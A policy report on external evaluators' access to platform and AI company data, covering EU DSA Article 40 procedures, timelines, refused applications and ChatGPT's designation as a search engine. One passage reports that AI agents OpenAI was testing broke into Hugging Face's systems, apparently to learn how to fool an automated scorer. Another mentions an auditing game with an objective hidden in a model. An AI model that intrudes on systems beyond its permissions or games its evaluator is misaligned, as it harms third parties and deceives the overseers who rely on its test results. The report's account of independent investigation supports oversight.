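# Giving external evaluators access to platform and AI company data while protecting trade secrets and privacy

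## Why outsiders need company data, and what they ask for

Companies that run online platforms or build artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold most of the evidence needed to judge those products. A social network has records of which posts its ranking software showed to which users. An AI developer has the model, the data used to train it, the results of its own safety tests and users' conversations with the model. Outsiders see only their own feeds and chats. A researcher who wants to know whether a platform steers teenagers towards harmful material, or whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon, therefore has to ask the company being studied for data or access to its systems.

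Companies often refuse these requests, and not necessarily in bad faith. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) accepts as legitimate the concerns that owners of AI systems usually raise about user privacy, system security and intellectual property. These concerns are harder to accommodate because the sensitive material is often the same material evaluators need as evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings, quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), said that what an AI company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

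### Platform data before there was a right to it

For years, social media researchers relied on tools that companies offered for free and could withdraw. Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program request data from another, gave academics data on about 10 million tweets a month. In February 2023, months after Elon Musk bought the company (now X), Twitter told them that free access would end. The new price was $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). At that rate, the old monthly allowance would have cost $100,000. By November, researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform, The Japan Times (2023) reported, based on a survey and nearly a dozen interviews.

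Meta followed in 2024 by closing CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists watch in real time how public posts spread on its platforms. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* reports that the tool had exasperated Meta's executives for four years. After Meta announced the closure, dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch, sent a letter asking it to keep the tool running until at least January 2025 so that they could use it during the US presidential election (Fortune, 2024). Meta still closed it on August 14, twelve weeks before the vote. The company pointed researchers to a successor, the Meta Content Library, which Platformer thought was better in some ways but open to far fewer people.

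In its closing notice, *CrowdTangle* (2024), Meta described the library as a way to meet new regulatory requirements on data-sharing. The European Union had by then written one into Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online services. The article lets vetted researchers, whom a national authority has approved for one specific project, request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, contrasts this legal right with the closures at Twitter and Meta, though she adds that turning it into working access has proved hard. The DSA also protects research on public data, and the European Commission has already enforced that protection. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the law. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance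 Decision*, lists obstruction of researchers as one of three grounds. X's terms of service barred people from collecting public information independently, and its formal access procedure created further obstacles. The other two grounds concerned X's paid checkmarks and its advertising archive, so the size of the fine is weak evidence of how heavily the Commission weighed the researchers' complaint. X also had to fix the problems with researcher access, within 90 working days according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The groups that wrote to Meta in 2024 had no comparable legal means to compel it to act.

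AI evaluators mostly work as platform researchers did before the law. Their access depends on the developer's discretion and often amounts to no more than sending queries to the model, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes. An example from October 2026 shows how much access can vary even between the same developer and evaluator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, the same access to its internal systems as an employee has, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Four days after that article, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under older terms. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and they described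 their review as relatively lightweight.

### The model, the usage data and the company's records

In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to be able to assess AI systems, significant incidents of real-world harm, and companies' practices in training, deployment and oversight. This covers the model itself, usage data (records of how people use the system, above all their conversations with it), and company records such as training details, safety logs and internal reports. A company may have good reason to withhold some of this material but not all of it.

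Two legal terms, "trade secret" and "personal data", recur in the objections. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's method for choosing and filtering training data can qualify, since a competitor who learned it could copy it. Personal data, in EU law, means any information about a living person who can be identified, either directly or by combining details. Deleting the name from a conversation is therefore not enough if the user has mentioned an employer, a town and an illness. A company can agree by contract to show an evaluator its own trade secrets, but it cannot sign away the privacy of its users, who take no part in the negotiation.

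Evaluators need access to the underlying model to find out what a system *could* do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards around a released product can hide what the model is capable of, so a refusal from the public chatbot doesn't show that the model is unable to help. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. A malicious evaluator could use this version to prepare a cyberattack, and deeper access makes it easier to reconstruct the model's design. This access mainly puts security and trade secrets at risk. It poses little risk to users' privacy, although determined outsiders have extracted pieces of training data by querying models.

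Usage data can show how a system affects the people who use it. Beers and Toner give the example of checking logs to see whether a chatbot produces toxic responses. A laboratory test can show that it sometimes does, but not how often this happens to real users, because the testers don't know what real users type. Sharing logs with outsiders puts users' privacy at risk, but outsiders already read some chats. OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A developer that does this can hardly argue that only the user may ever see a chat, but it can still argue about who reads it, for what purpose, and what the user was told.

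Outsiders need company records to establish how something happened and to check the company's own account. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how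 the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, which nobody could have discovered from outside the company.

The same transcripts were commercially sensitive. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

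Some records are sensitive mainly because they could help attackers. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, for example, may have no commercial value. Companies tend to classify such records as intellectual property, but it would help to classify them separately because they need different protection. A promise not to work for a rival protects a training method, but a list of working attacks needs secure storage whoever holds it.

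### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators can be given different levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, the most limited level, they can only submit inputs to a system and read the outputs. This may be enough to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a policy document from the US government's telecommunications agency. A tester might submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. If the tester uses real applications, even black-box testing involves personal data.

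Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of candidates, each with its own probability, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a model would give a certain dangerous answer once in a hundred tries. A black-box tester who collects a hundred replies still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, since 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37. A tester with log-probabilities can calculate the likelihood of that exact wording by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. But Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can also reveal the model's size and architecture, which developers guard.

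White-box access gives evaluators a model's full internals, including its weights, the numerical values that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an "auditing game" in which teams had to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. The first team's success cannot be attributed to the weights alone, because it also had the training data. Companies resist this level of access most because anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

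Not everyone uses these terms in this way. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, grey-box access means the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, without any of the model's internals. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" could therefore provide token probabilities, which can reveal trade secrets, or chat logs, which can contain personal data, so a contract would do better to list the items to be shared. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids some of this ambiguity by using a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and internal test results.

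### Studying records and testing a live model

Platform researchers mostly study what has already happened. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 pilot project in which researchers examined whether the algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video service, favoured sexually suggestive videos. The company already had all the data they needed, in a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers wrote their analysis on mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and allowed it to run on the real records. They found that highly suggestive videos got no disproportionate boost.

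Beers and Toner also describe a later trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. The institute supplied a set of biology questions and put them to a model. Existing logs could not have provided the answers, because nobody had yet asked the questions. The trial was a rehearsal using an old public model (GPT-2) and public questions, so it tested the procedure, not a dangerous system. It still shows how an AI evaluator's needs can differ from a platform researcher's. Platform researchers sometimes run experiments, for instance with dummy accounts, but a legal right to data can serve most of their work by making a company hand over, or open up, something it already has. An AI evaluator often needs the company to keep a system running and let an outsider operate it.

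A researcher can describe a dataset in advance for an authority to approve, but a tester can't specify every question in advance because later questions depend on earlier replies. Testing also uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 in model usage credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

Records of last year's recommendations will still be useful next year if the company has kept them, but a test meant to inform the decision to release a model loses much of its value once the model is out. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had one week. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and find only the obvious weaknesses. More time creates another problem, because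 developers keep changing a model until shortly before release and the version tested may not be the one the public gets. A request procedure that takes several months would therefore work for the Dailymotion study but not for pre-release testing.

Even when records of an incident exist, they may not be enough. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators at OpenAI could read what the agents had written but could not query the main model involved. Before that investigation, METR had published a list of what a thorough inquiry would need. The Decoder summarised the list as complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches through the training data, and the ability to run every model involved. METR wanted that ability partly to find out whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, which requires recreating the circumstances and running the model again.

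## How researchers obtain platform data under EU law

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data, and success on one is a poor predictor of success on the other. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as posts and comments, and researchers apply to the company for it. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see, such as records of which posts reached which users. To get this data, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that vets them. If the coordinator approves the project, it orders the company to provide the data.

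Both routes cover only designated services, which are the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has placed under the DSA's strictest duties. Researchers can use either route only to study systemic risks, which in the DSA are large-scale harms that a designated service may cause, for instance to elections, minors or fundamental rights. Research for other purposes, such as a linguist's study of internet slang, does not qualify.

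### Public data, requested from the company

Companies have had to provide public data since 2023, under fairly light entry conditions. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025), only researchers seeking non-public data must also be affiliated with a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. Staff of a non-profit group can therefore use the public route. Researchers can live anywhere, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a guide from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute.

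X read Article 40 much more narrowly, and the decision that fined it in December 2025 rejected several of its readings. X charged researchers for access, which the Commission found unlawfully restricts research on public data, particularly when a company offers no alternative, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X also turned away applicants from outside the EU, citing data protection, although Article 40 requires only that the research concern risks in the EU. The decision also bars companies from rejecting applicants solely because they don't belong to an institution. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists slow reviews, tight quotas and thin staffing among X's other failings, and reports that companies may not use their terms of service to ban scraping, the automated collection of public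 pages.

The Commission attributed a substantial part of the €120 million fine, €40 million, to these breaches of researcher access. But the decision came about two years after the duty began, which is a long time for researchers to wait.

Companies still disagree about what data they must provide. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that even the line between public and private data remains in dispute. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejects about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Some of the tracking behind these figures relies on researchers' own reports, and the two companies may attract different applicants. Still, such a large gap under the same law suggests that the outcome depends heavily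 on which company receives the application.

Researchers whose requests are approved may still receive data of little use. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", and the *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* guide also records data quality problems on the public route, along with stalled requests. Incomplete data can do more damage than a refusal, because researchers may not know that anything is missing. For example, a team counting undisclosed political advertisements would undercount those that users saw if the API left out every post that moderators later removed, and nothing in the dataset would reveal the omission.

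### Data catalogues and the problem of asking for the unknown

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is the coordinator for most of the large American and Chinese platforms. On its guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells applicants for non-public data to first assess whether public data would meet their needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for non-public data and took effect on October 29, 2025. Under it, researchers may request data that is available elsewhere if they show that the other source is unreliable or provides the data in an unusable format.

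First, each designated service must publish a data catalogue that describes the data researchers can request and how it is structured. The catalogue should cover in particular the systemic risks that the company has identified in its annual risk assessment and the measures it has taken against them. It need not be exhaustive, and researchers may request data that it omits. The company also proposes access conditions, which are the legal, technical and organisational terms on which it would provide each kind of data, but these proposals don't bind the coordinator.

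The regulation's preamble lists many examples of data, including users' profiles and networks of contacts, the content that individual users saw and how they reacted to it, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, and the changelogs of moderation systems. It also lists the results of tests that companies run on new features before launch, which are the closest example to the internal safety tests that AI evaluators want to see.

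Weller called the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial so far", as Bruns records, and GESIS was about to launch a monitor to track them. She advised applicants to imagine what data a platform must hold to work as it does, such as user profiles, content labels and flags on suspect posts, and to ask for that. This is sensible advice, but applicants still have to describe the scope, format and, where possible, the specific attributes of data they have never seen, and then prove that they need it. If they guess wrong, the company can truthfully reply that it has no such data.

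Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data", and argues that platform companies use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. The examples in the preamble favour a broader reading because they include records of what one person saw, which are not aggregated and usually not anonymous. But a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duties of its own. A researcher who wants the internal instructions that moderators follow, for example, may first have to argue that a document counts as data.

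### The application and the coordinator's decision

Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. They can submit to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base or to the one in their own country, but the company's home coordinator always decides. That was Ireland's coordinator for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*, a late 2025 review by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A team comparing several platforms must file a separate application for each.

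The application has to meet seven criteria, which cover the researcher's affiliation, independence and funding, data security, the need for the data and the time frame, the link to systemic risk, and free publication of the results. Within 80 working days of submission, the coordinator must either issue a reasoned request, which is a binding demand that the company give the vetted researchers specified data, or tell the lead researcher why it could not issue one.

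The coordinator spends much of that time designing the access conditions, weighing the sensitivity of the data against the needs of the study in each case. It may let the researchers download the data or require them to use a secure processing environment, a controlled workspace where they can analyse the data but not take it away. It may consult data protection authorities and outside experts, who must declare that they have no ties to either side. If the coordinator needs more time, it must explain the delay and set a new date, but the regulation does not limit the length of the extension.

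The Irish coordinator's governing statute, the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009), also allows it to demand more information from an applicant at any time before it decides, including information that would help it draft the reasoned request. This can help a weak application succeed, but it also makes the 80 days less predictable for researchers on fixed-term grants.

A reasoned request states the date by which the company must provide access, the date access ends, and the conditions of access. The coordinator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can copy what worked and companies can see which arguments a coordinator has already considered.

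### When the company objects

The company first has a formal say when it receives the reasoned request. The DSA then gives it 15 days to submit an amendment request, which asks the coordinator to change the demand. The company can argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that providing it would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, either another means of access or other data that would serve the same purpose.

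The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. On the first ground, it checks whether the company has substantiated the problem and whether the problem is permanent or temporary. Encryption, for example, might put messages permanently beyond the company's reach, while a technical fault might last a week. If either side is slow to answer a question, the coordinator must still decide on time with the information it has, so a company cannot delay the decision by stalling.

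A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision on its amendment request can ask for mediation within five working days. The company and the coordinator then have up to 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin the mediation, which may last no more than 40 working days. The company pays the full cost. The coordinator can decline to take part, and it decides whether to invite the researcher. If the mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

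Mediation thus can delay access to the data, but it doesn't let the company overturn the coordinator's decision. The regulation has no express rule on whether the company may withhold the data during mediation. It treats the coordinator's decision as the basis for further steps after mediation fails, which suggests that the parties wait until then. A company can also go to court at any stage. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing from an Irish law firm, advises that a company which believes a researcher has no right to any data may need to challenge the reasoned request under Irish appeal rules, which have tight deadlines.

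When access opens, the company must supply the documents researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It may not restrict standard analytical tools or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request provides for them. It must tell the coordinator within three working days that access has begun, and report again when access ends. Access normally ends on the date in the reasoned request, though Matheson notes that researchers remain under monitoring and can lose access earlier.

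At this last step, nobody has to check that the company has delivered everything. The codebooks help a researcher notice a missing column, but they are little help in noticing that a tenth of the rows are missing. Given the complaints about public data, an outside check on completeness, even of a small random sample, would have been sensible.

### The longest path, in days

The time limits come from two laws and mix working days with calendar days, so they are hard to add up. The table converts them at five working days per week and ignores public holidays.

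| Step | Time limit | Days since application |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator issues a reasoned request | 80 working days | 112 |
| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days | 127 |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 142 |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days | 149 |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 177 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 233 |

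A fully contested request can therefore take 233 days, or more than seven and a half months, without anyone missing a deadline. If the company accepts the reasoned request, the wait drops to 112 days. Neither figure includes the months a university may need to put the application together, any extension of the first step, litigation, or the time the company gets to prepare the data.

This delay is tolerable for much platform research. A historian studying a past election can wait eight months, but someone who wants to study the next election as it happens has to apply well before the campaign starts and know by then which data will matter.

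An AI model may be replaced before an access request under the DSA's timetable is resolved. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 130 days later. If an evaluator had applied for access to Sonnet 4 on its release day under that timetable, the coordinator's decision would have been due on September 11, 18 days before Sonnet 4.5 came out. A fully contested request would have run until January 10, 2026, by which time many users had stopped using Sonnet 4.

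Studies of how people use a service would be less affected. For instance, how often teenagers talk to a chatbot about self-harm probably won't change suddenly when the company replaces the underlying model.

A researcher might be able to reduce the problem by asking for a service's records over a whole year, whichever models ran it. The European Commission's regulation does not expressly limit requests to data that existed on the day of the application, but the researcher would have to justify the longer period as necessary and proportionate.

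The company's objections and the mediation account for 121 of the 233 days, and the coordinator's first decision takes up the other 112. Shortening that decision would leave less time to examine security plans and work out conditions. Under the DSA, the whole examination starts again with each project. A regulator for AI could save more time by approving evaluators and their facilities in advance than by shortening deadlines, because it would then only have to consider which model or dataset they need for each new request.

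### The record since October 2025

In 2024, before the detailed rules existed, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux tested the right to data access with 27 requests across all the member states and obtained no meaningful data (*Regulating pressing systemic risks*, 2025). Demand still looked strong in Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), in which 103 of the 116 prospective applicants who responded intended to apply within the first twelve months. Together they expected to file 602 requests, according to Mason Hayes & Curran.

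Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), which reports on a meeting that the Commission and several coordinators held with the companies. Most of the applications sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. If the survey's respondents had filed at an even pace, the total by then would have been more than 300. But people don't always do what they tell a survey they intend to do, and some were probably waiting to see how the first applicants fared.

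Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, said that no applicant had received any data, but that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later, on September 16, Weller told an audience that coordinators had still not approved any application for non-public data, and that they typically go through several rounds of questions before considering approval.

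Even an application filed on May 19 would have reached its 80th working day by about September 10, so by the time Weller spoke, coordinators had refused, extended or not decided every one of the 49. The Commission's announcement gave no figure for refusals, so it is unclear how many fall into each group. Almost eleven months after the right took effect, researchers had obtained no approvals and no data through it.

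This also means that the second half of the procedure is untested. A company can invoke trade secrets, propose an alternative or ask for mediation only after it receives a reasoned request, which requires an approval. Companies' objections may yet prove to be the main obstacle, but the delays of the first eleven months arose between researchers and regulators.

### One refused application

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi have described one of the refusals in unusual detail. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how money shapes political content on TikTok. They were interested in Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and live streams seemingly gave some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks that December, so the link to systemic risk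 was plausible.

The researchers requested public material that was hard to obtain through TikTok's faulty API, such as posts with certain hashtags. They also requested internal material: records of posts that users had shared outside the platform, content that users had reported, and the guidelines TikTok's moderators follow. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The refusal came from Ireland 114 days later, on February 19, 2026.

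The application failed on five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved its status as researchers, had said too little about its independence from commercial interests, and had not shown that it could meet the security requirements. The Irish coordinator also found the justification for the data and time frames inadequate, and it wanted a clearer account of what the team would publish and how publication would comply with data protection rules. By elimination, the team met the other two criteria, which cover funding and whether the research addresses systemic risk.

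Some of these faults look trivial to an outsider. All three applicants worked full time at universities but could not prove it because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided the case. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply to an application made in the Netherlands, but the whole case fell under Irish law, and the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

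A more serious fault was that the team had written its security plan to the standards that had won it research grants, which were too low. Grant panels mostly judge whether the research is good, but a coordinator needs evidence for each point because it is preparing an order that a large company may challenge in court. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is in effect a legal filing by the institution, even though it is in a researcher's name, and that the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to be involved from the first day. They add that few researchers have ready access to all of those people.

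Judging the procedure by this case alone would be unfair, because the account comes from the applicants, their application was among the very first, and they filed partly to test the process before most of the guidance appeared. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) followed in December, and the regulator's fuller guidance was in its third version a year later. The applicants themselves defend strict safeguards for data this sensitive. But two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work in practice. If applicants with that preparation fail on five counts, a newcomer from a small university has little chance without help.

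The authors also point out that academics are rewarded for papers others can check, but a team that receives confidential platform data won't be able to show it to anyone, including peer reviewers. Better guidance won't solve this problem, and they suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of review and publication. An AI evaluator at a safety institute or auditing firm feels this pressure less, because a report can count as finished without a journal's approval, but the report's readers are no better able to check it.

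### Enforcement and the review of the DSA

Coordinators decide on applications, but the Commission enforces compliance by companies. So far it has enforced only the rules on public data, by fining X, opening several proceedings and accepting commitments from AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace. It can't punish a company for ignoring a reasoned request until a coordinator issues one.

The Commission is now reviewing the DSA itself. On December 4, 2026, it gave the public six weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to comment on how the law has worked. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, expects the review to be a formality. He also reports that senior officials have told civil society groups that their support on specific cases will probably shrink as the Commission brings more of its investigative work in-house. This may make sense for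 a regulator preparing for court, but it is a poor sign for outside research. The DSA treats researchers' findings as useful evidence for enforcement, and officials who expect to rely on their own investigators have less reason to fix a slow procedure for outside researchers.

### The British alternative

Researchers in the United Kingdom do not yet have an equivalent right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one through secondary legislation, but until they do, researchers cannot compel a platform to provide anything. The regulator, Ofcom, can compel platforms to provide data, and in October 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge by TikTok, X and Meta to its demands for large amounts of data on how they moderate harmful content, including content that reaches children. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) describes the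 case as the first legal test of this power. A public body can therefore obtain such data, but a regulator requests the data it needs for its own work and is not well placed to study whether its own rules are effective.

Boutopoulou raises this last point about the protections for teenagers that Meta agreed to in a 2026 US settlement, which the British government expects to be extended to UK users. Someone independent will have to check whether those protections work. She was the lead author of an expert taskforce's September 2026 report on access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) sets out the report's three proposals. One is clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public pages, and another is support for data donation, in which users pass on the data that platforms hold about them. Donation avoids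 the company's objections almost entirely, but volunteers are rarely typical users, and they can't donate data that the platform never shows them.

The third and most ambitious proposal is a statutory intermediary, an independent organisation that would accredit researchers, govern the data and manage secure access. It could do once much of the work that the DSA leaves to each university and repeats for each project. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team would still have had to justify its choice of data and time frame, but it might not have had to prove from scratch that three university employees could keep a dataset secure. The taskforce does not expect the intermediary to cover everything, and it wants platforms to keep offering APIs for research that needs real-time data.

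## AI services already covered by platform data rules

The DSA applies to some AI products, although EU lawmakers wrote it for services that carry other people's content and adopted it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In late 2025, the European Commission said that the DSA could cover large AI models built into designated services, Agence Europe reported. Google Search has been a designated service since 2023, so the law also covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The Commission has been investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X, since January 2026. It can also designate an AI product in its own right, as it first did with ChatGPT.

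### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people look for information across more or less the whole web, with results in any form. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT, which answers prompts partly by searching the web, is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition. The only other services in the category are Google Search, with 364 million monthly EU users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million (PPC Land, 2026).

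OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users for the six months to March 2026. Search Engine Journal notes that this figure covers users of ChatGPT's search function, not everyone who chats with it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives 120.4 million for the previous six months, so the figure rose by about a third. The Commission does not vouch for companies' counting methods, but OpenAI's figure is more than three times the threshold, so correcting a moderate error would not bring it below.

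OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also undergo annual independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on requests for its non-public data.

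Researchers will also gain a right to public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, take this to cover whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That may not be much, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, whereas anyone can read a public post on a social network. Conversations that users publish through a link are public, and so are many custom GPTs, the versions of the chatbot that users configure and share. An answer might also count as public because anyone could get a similar one by asking, but this is less clear. If it does, researchers could ask OpenAI for a way to submit thousands of test questions, which would give them a right to a modest form of black-box access.

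### Does the designation cover the chat function?

ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts, according to a 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, and answers the rest from what the model learned in training. The designation clearly covers answers based on a web search, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the rest.

The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, illustrates the narrow reading with a local election, where the DSA should cover a request for the candidates' names but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Earlier Commission decisions give this reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. It also based WhatsApp's designation on the number of people using one feature, Channels. Christel Schaldemose,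 a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, also thinks the law's strictest duties leave out risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency. She considers this a defect and has asked the Commission to clarify which rules apply.

Supporters of a broader reading can point out that the Commission designated "ChatGPT" even though the user count came from ChatGPT Search, as the law scholar Marco Bassini observes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. Vermeulen and Lemoine instead see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from such systems as well as from its service. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model answering from memory serves the same purpose as a search engine, because it too meets a user's need for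 information.

The related-system argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require treating a chat as a search. The same model writes both kinds of answer in the same window, and a user who asks about the candidates and then about how to vote may not notice when the model stops searching. But the argument is weaker for conversations unrelated to finding information, such as a lonely teenager's nightly chats. The Commission's announcement mentions minors and mental well-being, but it also covers Reddit and Roblox, so it doesn't show what OpenAI in particular must assess. In early September, the Commission still hadn't published the full text of the decision.

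The scope of the designation matters to researchers because vetted access has to serve the study of risks under Article 34. Under the narrow reading, they could request data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not on whether users become dependent on it. A request for chat data might force Coimisiún na Meán to take a position on the scope before the Commission does, because it would have to approve or refuse the request. OpenAI would have to go to court to dispute the scope, which is not one of the two grounds for an amendment request.

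### What counts as data

A researcher with a risk that the law clearly covers still has to ask for something that counts as "data", which the law leaves undefined. The best guide is recital 13 in the regulation's preamble, which gives examples written with platforms in mind. Most have a counterpart in a chatbot:

- Exposure histories record what each user saw. For ChatGPT, they would include its answers and the sources it cited.
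- Recommendation data includes the information a service uses to personalise what it shows, such as the details ChatGPT remembers about a user.
- A/B tests are experiments in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different groups and compares the results. OpenAI might test two ways of displaying links.
- Moderation changelogs are dated records of changes to the systems that filter or remove content. A chatbot's equivalent would show when its developer changed what it refuses to discuss.

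The European Commission also wrote in the recital that the data researchers can request may change over time, which helps anyone who wants to apply the list to AI.

Companies have argued for narrower definitions of "data". Annabell studied ten submissions, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated, that companies made while the regulation was in draft. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to providing raw data. If regulators accepted both positions, researchers would get no internal documents or individual records, and little besides statistics the company had already compiled.

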